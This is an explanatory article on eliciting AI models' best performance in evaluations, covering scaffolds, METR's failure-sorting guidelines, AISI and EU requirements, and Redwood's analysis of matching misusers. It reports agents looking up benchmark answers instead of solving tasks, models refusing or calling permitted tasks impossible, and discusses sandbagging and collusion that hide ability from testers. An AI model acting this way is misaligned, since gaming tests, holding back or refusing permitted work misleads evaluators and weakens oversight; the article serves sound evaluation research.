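# Elicitation in AI evaluation: searching for the prompts, tools and scaffolding that bring out a model's best performance

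## What elicitation is and why a test score depends on the set-up

In AI evaluation, elicitation means setting up an already trained model so that it performs as well as it can on a task. The models are mostly large language models, programs that developers train on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Evaluators run a model on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for marking each, and report the share it solves. That share depends on the model, but also on the wording of the instructions, the software the model may call, the program that runs the model, how much text it may produce and how many tries it gets. Elicitation changes these conditions rather than the model, although some evaluators also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further.

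The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation "part science, part craft". The Institute, which tests models for the British government, says its techniques include prompting the model to break a task up, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and having copies of the model criticise each other's answers.

A configuration is one complete choice of prompt, tools, scaffolding and other test settings. Testers who choose a poor configuration under-elicit the model, which means it scores well below what it could. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score the model would get with the best feasible configuration. Evaluators can't measure this gap directly because they don't know what that configuration is. They can only find better configurations and see how much the score improves.

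### One question, from prompt to answer

The parts of a configuration are easiest to see in a small task. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM-540B, a Google language model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. One question asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. Yao and colleagues wrote out a solution by hand and put it in the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts, as one of six worked examples. The model then had to work through new questions in the same way.

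The model had three tools. A search command returned the first five sentences of the Wikipedia article with a given name, or a list of similar names if no such article existed. A lookup command returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, and a finish command submitted the answer. A language model produces only text, so another program, called the scaffold, has to carry out these commands. The ReAct scaffold is about the simplest there is. The model writes a thought and a command, the scaffold executes the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from the longer text. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

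For the orogeny question, the loop runs five times. The model first makes a plan and searches for "Colorado orogeny". The sentences returned do not mention an eastern sector, so it looks up that phrase on the page and finds that the sector extends into the High Plains. It then searches for "High Plains" and gets a notice that the name covers two distinct regions. Its fourth command searches for the American one and returns an elevation range of around 1,800 to 7,000 feet, which the model submits as its answer in the fifth step. Without a lookup command in the scaffold, the model would have been stuck at the second step, whatever its ability.

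On many current models, the configuration also includes a reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. PaLM had no such setting, and the nearest equivalent was a prompt containing examples of step-by-step reasoning. The configuration also includes a token budget, which limits how much text the model may process on one task, measured in word fragments called tokens. Yao and colleagues used a cruder limit of seven rounds of the loop, after finding that more rounds did not help.

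The last part of the set-up is the number of attempts and the rule for turning several attempts into one answer. In one variant, Yao and colleagues had the model answer each question 21 times, with some randomness, and took the most common answer. Other testers train a second model to pick the likeliest answer. Some report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The choice of rule can change the score a good deal. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a system that succeeds 75% of the time and so passes three trials in a row only about 42% of the time. By the pass@k formula, the same system has a 98% chance of passing at least one of the three.

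Yao and colleagues ran PaLM through seven set-ups, on HotpotQA and on FEVER, a benchmark of claims to check against Wikipedia.

| Set-up | HotpotQA (% correct) | FEVER (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Written reasoning, then answer | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Written reasoning, majority of 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Tools without written reasoning | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Tools with written reasoning (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 |
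| Majority vote, then ReAct if no answer wins half the votes | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, then majority vote if the rounds run out | 35.1 | 62.0 |

Every row used the same PaLM model. Adding tools to written reasoning lowered its score by two points on HotpotQA but raised it by more than four on FEVER.

Testers can be wrong about why a set-up works. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the original explanation for ReAct, that mixing thoughts with actions helps the model plan. In its experiments with sequential tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the test problem. Even swapping in synonyms disrupted the results. ReAct may therefore help much less on a benchmark for which no close examples exist.

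### The size of the search

Suppose an evaluator can choose from 5 prompts, 8 sets of tools, 4 scaffolds, 3 reasoning settings, 4 token budgets and 3 attempt rules. That gives 5 × 8 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 5,760 configurations. Trying each one once on a benchmark of 100 tasks, at $2 per task, would cost about $1.15 million.

The numbers of options are invented, but the price is realistic. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 a run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which draws on the same leaderboard, reports a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent (a model in its scaffold) through eight benchmarks. Costs vary widely between agents. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), the coding agents Codex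 and Claude Code produced work of comparable quality at median costs of $0.60 and $4.19, respectively.

Evidence is mixed on whether evaluators can narrow their options in advance by, for instance, always choosing the highest reasoning setting. Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 runs. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) reports that higher effort raised task completion for two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. In the experiment with Codex and Claude Code, higher effort improved results on only some measures. Newer models may make better use of the extra reasoning, but the tasks also differed, and these results cannot separate the two explanations.

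So evaluators usually start from one sensible configuration and change one thing at a time. In the invented example, they would test the starting point and 21 single changes, or 22 configurations, for $4,400. This method can miss the best set-up because parts interact. A tester who began with PaLM's written reasoning and then added tools would have seen the HotpotQA score fall from 29.4% to 27.4%, and might reasonably have dropped the tools, even though the best set-up in the table combines tools with voting.

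Reading the failures makes the one-change-at-a-time search workable, because they suggest which change to try next. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are hacking exercises with a hidden string to find. The agents were built on nine models, all in a ReAct scaffold. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts. Another set off its provider's filter for policy violations in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages amounted to saying that the task was impossible as given. Two called tools in fewer than half of their turns, although they were instructed to call one every turn. None of this behaviour is good evidence about hacking skill, and a pass rate alone would have hidden it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has built a procedure for separating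 failures of this kind from those that reflect a real lack of ability.

Yao and colleagues did something similar by hand with a sample of ReAct's answers that were marked wrong on HotpotQA. In 47% of them the reasoning had gone wrong, and the model frequently got stuck in a loop, repeating its earlier thoughts and commands. In 23% the search had returned nothing useful. In 29% the answer was right but did not match the wording of the answer key. A scaffold that detects repetition might help with the first kind of failure, and a better search tool might help with the second. The third can be fixed by correcting the marking, which would raise the score without changing what the model does.

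Choosing the best of many configurations can also inflate the score through luck. Suppose all 5,760 configurations were equally good, and each had a 50% chance of solving any given task. On 100 tasks, most would score within about 10 points of 50%, but the luckiest would score around 68%. To avoid reporting a lucky score, evaluators tune the configuration on one set of tasks, the dev set, and score the chosen configuration on a separate set, the test set. The split also guards against prompts that contain hints about particular tasks. It works only if no information leaks between the two sets. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard all their results for one customer-service scaffold, which relied on worked examples, after log analysis revealed leaked data.

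### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that solves a task in one configuration can solve that task, but a failure shows only that the model failed in that configuration, and there are thousands of others. Let *S(c)* be a model's true success rate in configuration *c*, and *S\** the highest rate that any feasible configuration would give. Then *S(c)* ≤ *S\** for every *c*, so the elicitation gap, *S\** − *S(c)*, can be zero but never negative. This is what evaluators mean when they call a score a lower bound on ability.

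A success shows that a model can do a task only if the model solved it legitimately. In the logs that Kapoor and colleagues inspected, some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, instead of solving the task. Lucky guesses are also weak evidence of ability, and on a small set of tasks they can push the measured score above the model's true success rate.

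A score can also be a very loose lower bound on a model's ability. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grading rejected 96.12 when the answer key had 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance and could not be reproduced exactly. After these faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%. Anthropic gives no breakdown, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from better elicitation rather than from fixing the benchmark.

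Failures are still useful evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation that unstable output, ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer might explain, and infers a weakness only from consistent failure across similar tasks. Similarly, if a model fails the same tasks under several serious set-ups, and the transcripts show that it understood its instructions, inability becomes the likelier explanation. This is still an inference, and its strength depends on how hard the testers tried.

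A score means little without a description of the set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a capability claim with no such description is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, distinguish two ways of comparing models. If two models score 62 and 58 in the same configuration, the difference supports a claim about the models under that configuration. If testers tuned a separate configuration for each, the scores compare two complete systems, and better engineering may account for the gap. Thorough elicitation pushes testers towards separate tuning, which is the right choice for finding out how much a model can do but a poor one for ranking models apart from their set-ups.

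### Measuring the gain in training compute

A ten-point gain on a maths benchmark is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a general-knowledge quiz. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It compares the effect of an improvement, such as a new tool, with the effect of more training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Researchers measure the score of a model trained with compute *C*, first without the improvement and then with it. They then estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score. The gain is *C′*/*C*, so a gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score on that benchmark as much as using five times the training compute would.

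Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), illustrates the method. Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, and it then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, maths and questions about time. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain is above 20. Toolformer did not improve significantly on translation, even with a translation tool, so the gain there is 1.

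Davidson and colleagues sorted the improvements they surveyed into five types. The table gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on three kinds of benchmark | 1 |
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores a tree of possible actions | over 10 on a coding benchmark | about 80 |
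| Choice among solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths benchmark | 200 |
| Data | Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | 1 |

Most of the improvements came out above 5 and some above 20, while the fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training. (The fifth type, with its new training data, goes further than most evaluators go when they elicit.)

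These figures are dated, and they were rough even when published. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments for their survey and took their numbers from other papers, whose authors had reason to choose benchmarks that flattered their methods. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning rests partly on a large PaLM model that Google had undertrained for its size, which inflates the gain, and a check against newer models gave smaller gains. The unit is also misleading where extra training barely helps, because even a small improvement then produces an enormous ratio. It is meaningless for many scaffolds, because no amount of training lets a bare model browse the web or run code. Davidson and colleagues put little confidence in any single estimate and more in the general picture that cheap changes after training can help as much as 10 to 100 times more training compute. That seems a fair reading,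 but they suspected diminishing returns when testers combine several improvements, so multiplying the gains together would probably overstate the total.

Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities want a score close to a model's maximum, in large part because these improvements are cheap. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but many people can write a better prompt or scaffold for one, and they have months or years after its release to do so. Some of them will probably find set-ups that the first tester missed. A developer who released the model because it failed a test in a weak configuration would then have relied on a limit that did not exist. Davidson and colleagues recommended testing with the best improvements available and adding a safety buffer, so that protective measures start below the level of ability that causes concern. *Restricting the Model, Missing the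 System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions, and that they test open-weight models before release, because anyone can download them and the developer has no control afterwards. Not every user will reach the maximum, and the AI Security Institute also uses elicitation experiments to judge what attackers with different levels of skill, knowledge and computing power could get out of the same model.

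## Written procedures for elicitation and the rules that call for it

In March 2024 METR published guidelines for eliciting a model's best performance before scoring it on a suite of tasks. METR designed them for tests of how well a model can carry out long computer tasks on its own, but meant them to work for other abilities too. The target is the score a model could reach after a moderate amount of further work on its set-up. To estimate that score without doing all of the work, evaluators set the model up reasonably well, read its failures, and give it credit for those they judge more work would easily remove.

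METR had three reasons for crediting a model with successes it has not yet achieved. A thief who copies the model, or an employee with access to it, could fine-tune it. Users of a widely available model may find better prompts than the evaluators did. A developer could also adjust a model to fail a test's particular tasks while keeping most of its underlying ability. Evaluators who try to elicit the model's best performance are harder to fool this way.

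Evaluators start with what METR calls basic elicitation. They lightly fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and keep working towards a goal. The scaffold must at least let the model reason in writing, run commands and see the output, and handle tasks too long for its context (the amount of text it can take in at once). METR published some simple scaffolds and expected AI companies to have much better ones. This stage is not finished if a new model uses its tools noticeably worse than older models did. Evaluators who have several versions of the model or scaffold should use the strongest.

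### Three kinds of failure

The evaluators then run the model on the dev set and sort its failures into three types: spurious, real and tradeoff.

A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any set of tasks. METR's examples include a scaffold that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and a model that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of its token budget left. A failure is also spurious if the model wrongly insists it cannot use the internet or makes a mistake because it doesn't know today's date. Bugs always count as spurious, including bugs in the task itself, such as faulty automatic marking.

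METR calls a failure "real" if it has no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept or struggle to use information from earlier in a long task. The label is slightly misleading, because METR also counts some elicitation failures as real, namely those that a better scaffold would fix if it would take a lot of labour to find or build.

Some problems are tradeoffs, where an easy fix for one task may hurt performance on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes, but one that hurries will make more mistakes on other tasks. A browsing tool may misread certain websites, each of which needs its own patch.

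Spurious failures can be hard to tell from real ones when the fault lies in the model's behaviour. METR counts such a fault as spurious if an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to recognise it, and the mistakes are mostly in the same direction. For example, a model that always expects its tasks to be easier than they are has a bad habit that a little training can correct. METR treats it as a real limitation if a model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the effort different approaches take, because this shows poor judgement.

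On the dev set, evaluators fix every spurious failure, try to fix tradeoffs without tailoring the set-up to the dev tasks, and make an honest attempt to fix real failures. They may stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and have either addressed every major type of failure or addressed the five biggest causes and found new types appearing in their place. A real failure counts as addressed once they have tried to fix it, even if the attempt doesn't succeed.

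Evaluators then run the model on the test set, where they may repair only spurious failures and any other types they decided to patch while working on the dev set. For these failures, METR lets them fix the problem and rerun the task, correct the run at the point where it went wrong and let it continue, or count the run as a success.

METR based its recommendations on its experience of testing models and described them as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method or run experiments to see whether the three types are distinct in practice. The limit of five causes is likewise a practical guess.

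### A run with forty failures

Suppose a model attempts a development set of 100 tasks and fails 40. The evaluators read the 40 transcripts, sort the failures and try to fix them, with the following invented results.

| Failure | Type | Tasks failed | Repair | Still failed after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses on ethical grounds | Spurious | 7 | Light fine-tuning | 2 |
| Scaffold cuts off the instructions | Spurious | 5 | Bug fix | 1 |
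| Answer in the wrong format | Spurious | 4 | Reminder in the prompt | 1 |
| Runs out of tokens through over-careful checking | Tradeoff | 6 | Running count of tokens left | 2 |
| Browser misreads some pages | Tradeoff | 4 | None | 4 |
| Wrong reasoning about a technical concept | Real | 9 | Worked examples | 9 |
| Loses track of earlier information | Real | 5 | Note-taking tool | 3 |

The model now solves 12 of the 16 tasks that it had failed spuriously. The repair exposed a different weakness in the other four. The model reasoned wrongly in two of them and abandoned a workable approach too early in the other two, a problem the evaluators had not seen before. The running count of tokens helped the model solve four tasks, but it also made the model rush and fail one that it had previously solved. The score rises from 60 to 77.

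METR's rule lets the evaluators stop here. They have fixed all the spurious failures and addressed the five most common causes, and a new type of failure has appeared. The browser was not among those five causes, so they don't have to fix it.

They then run the model on a test set of 100 new tasks, and it fails 32. Five of these failures are spurious. Three were caused by server crashes, and two were refusals of a kind that the fine-tuning had missed. The evaluators rerun the five tasks and the model solves three, which makes the final score 71. If they had counted all five as successes, as METR also permits, the score would have been 73. The drop from 77 on the dev set to 71 on the test set could easily be due to chance, since each set has only 100 tasks.

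The result depends on the evaluator correctly separating spurious failures from ordinary ones. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, and the evaluator mistakes its ordinary failures for spurious ones. Rerunning each failure once gives the model a second chance and raises its success rate on that task to 75%. Counting the failures as successes raises it to 100%. A score with such corrections is also no longer a strict lower bound, because it includes an estimate of what the model would have done.

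METR is much stricter about overturning successes. Evaluators may alter and rerun a task that looks too easy only if the code has a clear bug or if people who repeat the task also find it significantly easier than before. They may discard a task as memorised only if they have specific evidence beyond a high score, such as long passages copied word for word from a published solution. METR feared that evaluators who wanted a low total would otherwise explain successes away. Both rules push the score upwards, and overestimating is the safer error when testing for dangerous abilities.

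METR also lists red flags. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on six runs of one task, the task may be ambiguous, or the scaffold may sometimes crash. Success rates should fall from near 100% on the easiest tasks to near zero on the hardest. A low rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and a few successes on very hard tasks suggest lucky guesses. If the total drops after evaluators exclude or rerun some tasks, they may be gaming the test. A dev score far above the test score suggests that the evaluators have overfitted the set-up to the dev tasks.

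An outside reviewer can check much of this from the transcripts, because the evaluators must explain every remaining failure. They must also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. This declaration covers only known approaches that would predictably help, and METR conceded that a team trying 100 strategies might still find a large gain within a week. Ideally, another team would then test the declaration by trying to beat the score. METR has since measured how much extra elicitation adds for several models.

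Other groups have adopted parts of the scheme. The best-practice list in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* repeats METR's wording on basic fine-tuning and recommends that companies publish enough detail for outsiders to judge the elicitation. The EU's 2025 code of practice for AI developers requires engineering support for finding bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score, which are in effect spurious failures. METR drew mainly on the EU code for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for AI companies.

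### Why the final score needs new tasks

Luck can inflate the best score even in a small search. Suppose a team tries 20 configurations on a dev set of 50 tasks, and each configuration truly succeeds half the time. If all the results are independent, each configuration's score has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or 7.1 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best configuration will score about 50 + 1.87 × 7.1 = 63%, so the team will see a gain of 13 points from changes that did nothing. Any one configuration has a 10% chance of reaching 60%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 88%. On new tasks, the winner will score 50% on average.

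Luck matters less when the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. If every configuration solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average is still 50%, but the best of 20 configurations will score only about 58%. Using more tasks also reduces the effect of luck. With 200 tasks of equal difficulty instead of 50, the best of 20 will score about 57%.

New tasks also expose overfitting, which repeated runs on the dev set would not.

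*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. The Network calls tuning on the data used for the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for free exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

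On a benchmark of 100 tasks, this leaves only 20 to 30 for the final score. For a model that succeeds half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 18 to 22 points, so the team has removed a bias of perhaps 10 points but added a good deal of noise. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks in each set usually matters more. For a small benchmark, writing more tasks is probably a better use of time than trying more prompts.

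The document mostly excludes tests of agents and refers evaluators to METR's protocol and other sources for them. It also calls for a record of what evaluators changed at each step, why they changed it, how the score changed, and which settings they discarded.

### The UK checklist

The AI Security Institute announced a checklist for elicitation experiments on 16 July 2025, after two months of work to standardise practice across its teams. The checklist focuses more on experimental design than METR's guidelines, which are mostly about how to interpret failures.

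Researchers first establish a baseline so they can measure how much a new prompt or scaffold improves performance. They choose a type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They guard against data leakage between the dev and test sets and account for differences between the tasks in each. They report their results in a common format.

The Institute asks its researchers to report negative results, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. These reports also help readers judge whether a high score could be due to chance. Readers may take a configuration that scored 63% for an improvement if they don't know that it was the best of 20 and that the other 19 scored around 50%.

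The rest of the checklist covers what the Institute calls craftsmanship: writing prompts, building scaffolds, catching egregious failures, and making sure the model uses its tools properly. The Institute says researchers should try every prompting technique that could help. It treats some of this advice as "evolving norms" and has set up a working group to develop it. It acknowledges that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. A team could follow every experimental rule and still under-elicit a model because nobody thought of the right scaffold.

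The Institute also hopes to use elicitation for forecasting, since tasks that a model can do today only with elaborate help may be ones that later models will do without it. The Institute describes this approach as promising but does not yet claim that it works.

### How much effort is enough

None of these procedures defines exactly when a search has gone far enough. In a companion protocol for testing whole models, METR judges adequacy by asking, "could another team rapidly and predictably improve model performance on the test set tasks?" The question assumes a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. For each task, the computing budget should be at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the work. A task that takes an expert eight hours at $100 an hour would get at least $1,600.

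METR's scoring rule shows how much can depend on elicitation. METR groups tasks into levels, with tasks at each level taking people about four times as long as those at the level below. It averages the model's success rate within each level, adds up the averages to get *L*, and converts this into a horizon of 4^*L* / 60 hours. For example, a model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the five lowest levels, and 0% on all higher levels, has an *L* of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours.

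If spurious failures spoil half the tasks at one level, fixing them can add up to 0.5 to *L*. An increase of 0.5 doubles the horizon, since 4^0.5 = 2. METR tentatively judged that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, so a model measured at 0.9 hours would pass but would no longer do so if the fixes raised its horizon to 1.8 hours. METR called the protocol a "0.1 version" and suggested very cautious thresholds. Before comparing a score with a threshold, evaluators should also adjust it for the progress that further months of elicitation might bring.

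The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) turns some of these ideas into commitments for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Developers who sign must use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. The methods listed are more computing at test time, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

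The Code also sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Developers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", and they must match the expected use of the model, including the scaffolds and tools that customers will connect to it. The demand for state-of-the-art techniques is stricter than the first minimum if the likely misusers are amateurs, but if they are a well-funded laboratory, developers must match that laboratory's methods.

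The provisions on resources are more concrete. The Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods, close to METR's month. That time has to cover designing or adapting the tests, debugging and running them, and analysing the results. Evaluators should have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and reruns. They should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and to its internal activity and written reasoning where appropriate.

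Outside evaluators depend on the developer for all of this, and often get much less access than they want. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists similar needs, including the ability to switch safeguards off, permission to fine-tune the model, and enough time. It adds regular technical discussions with the company's testers, who can share internal results for comparison and pass on the elicitation techniques that work, so that outsiders don't spend their few weeks rediscovering them. Under the Code, developers must give independent evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission.

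Developers can do without outside evaluators if a serious search finds no qualified ones, or if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. To claim that it is as safe, they must show, among other things, that it scores no higher than the earlier model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. Under-elicitation could therefore both understate the new model's capabilities and let its developer avoid a closer examination. The Commission asks developers to allow a wide safety margin for such measurement errors.

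Outsiders cannot easily judge how far companies follow the Code on elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirements with what eight companies reported about their leading models. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes flexible token limits in hacking tests and scores based on five attempts in some biological and chemical tests. The survey covers only what companies chose to publish, and the techniques they list do not show how well they applied them.

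OpenAI deals with the uncertainty mainly by reading the results cautiously. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code, treats one-time elicitation "as a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling, on capabilities" that may emerge in real use. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes almost the same sentence from an older OpenAI policy. OpenAI therefore adds safety margins, and says it has treated models as over a danger threshold when it could not rule this out. It did so in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released, after internal tests and expert opinion left it unable to rule out critical hacking ability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

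OpenAI also uses quick, automated evaluations to help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. But a score is a lower bound on a model's ability. A low score can rule out a dangerous ability only if the elicitation gap is smaller than the safety margin, which is the distance between the score and the threshold. OpenAI gives no figure for this margin in its passage on accepting risk. It says it also weighs other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model and expensive tests by outside groups.

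Anthropic defines its thresholds partly by who might misuse a model. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold concerns significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns new weapons and a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of leading universities. Anthropic says it means the sorts of teams "that would be realistic for real-world threat actors". It also says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This leaves room for better methods but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether Anthropic followed its plan.

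One of Anthropic's two tests for automated AI research is whether models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. A scaffold that did this at 50 times the cost of the staff would not meet the test. Evaluators who know such a limit can leave out configurations that exceed it. For a weapons threshold, the relevant limit would instead be what hypothetical misusers could afford.

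### Whose effort to match

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines what it means to match a misuser. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to manage untrustworthy AI systems, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation, although the techniques for them overlap.

Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what people could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model. The developer hires testers to stand in for people who might misuse the model. The misusers will probably not get more out of the model than the testers did if the testers have more labour and skill. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors. They would probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model and be more skilled individually.

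Testers have a harder time matching the efforts of a wider public. A team of five testers working eight hours a day for the Code's 20 business days puts in 800 hours. If 1,000 hobbyists spend two hours each on the same model, they put in 2,000. Much of their work will be duplicated, and few of them will be experts, but only one needs to find a better scaffold and publish it. Redwood accepts that no team can match the whole open-source community, but argues that testers can keep pace with the lone terrorist because they can read the same publications he relies on.

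That holds only if testing continues after the first evaluation. Redwood recommends repeating the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods improve, so that the developer can notice a dangerous change and respond. Repeat testing helps only while the developer still controls the model, so developers of open-weight models need to forecast how elicitation will improve and leave a wider safety margin before release.

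Generalization-bounding elicitation instead addresses the worry that something the model encounters after release will unlock behaviour that never appeared in the test. For instance, the model might be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in tests. Imitating a terrorist more skilfully doesn't solve this, because the obstacle is the model's own behaviour. Evaluators need a pessimistic stand-in for the model itself, which they usually try to create by training the model to do its best on dangerous tasks.

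Training works well against failings that appear across many tasks. It will probably remove a general aversion to harmful requests, because the model will show that aversion on many of the training tasks. Sandbagging confined to a narrow set of tasks is harder to remove. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks, fine-tune the model on five and test it on the other five. If the model holds back only on collusion (secretly cooperating with another AI system) and the collusion task is in the test set, the training never penalises it for holding back.

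Human examples are also an imperfect guide to a model's best performance. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Redwood notes that AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts. A model trained to copy the experts might give up a strategy that suits it better. Evaluators can test how well their methods bring out hidden ability by trying them on a model they have deliberately locked to hide abilities they know it has.

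## METR's attempts to get more out of GPT-4, o1, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5

METR's evaluation protocol leaves a safety margin for improvements that other people might make to a model's set-up after the test. In March 2024, METR published a small study of how wide that margin might need to be. The researchers measured how much GPT-4, by then a year old, improved at computer tasks when OpenAI trained it further. They then tried to raise its success rate further themselves with better prompts, better tools and more computing. METR has since done similar work on several newer models, often with little time, and the gains have varied a good deal between models.

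### GPT-4 in four scaffolds

The researchers built four scaffolds, which roughly retrace how METR's own agents had developed over the previous year.

| Scaffold | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Basic | A short prompt, with Bash (a command line) and Python as the only tools |
| Chat | The same tools, called through OpenAI's chat format and its built-in syntax for tools |
| All tools | Extra tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and images, with revised prompts and sturdier code |
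| All tools and reward model | Eight candidate actions at every step, from which a second model picked one |

A reward model predicts how highly people would rate something. METR made this one by fine-tuning the same model that proposed the actions, using 8,947 human ratings.

The test had 195 tasks in 12 families. In some, the agent had to repair a faulty server, copy a simple web game, or keep a program running while another program tried to shut it down. In others, it had to answer difficult science questions, which it could research online, or make rough numerical estimates without the internet. METR ran each task in the small families three times, which gave those families more weight. Even so, questions and reasoning problems made up about 61% of the total, coding and computer administration 36%, hacking 2% and AI research 1%. The researchers dropped candidate tasks that they had used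 while developing their agents.

Each agent could process 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. METR didn't tell the agents about this limit, so it could calculate afterwards how they would have scored with fewer tokens. The agents' success rates had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the results.

The raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text, solved 5% of the tasks in the basic scaffold, even with a worked demonstration in its prompt. OpenAI's June 2023 version solved 30% in the same scaffold. The difference came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. METR's three more elaborate scaffolds raised the score to 38%.

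The last two figures differ by 8 points, and each has a margin of error of 6 points. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a margin of error of √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points, so the true gain from METR's work could be anything from about zero to 16 points. This range is only a rough guide, because both agents attempted the same tasks and the errors were not really independent, but METR also found that the gain was not statistically significant.

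METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. The data support a limited version of this claim. Even a gain of 16 points would be smaller than the gain from OpenAI's post-training, which improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. An evaluator who had tested only the raw model would have underestimated GPT-4 by about that much.

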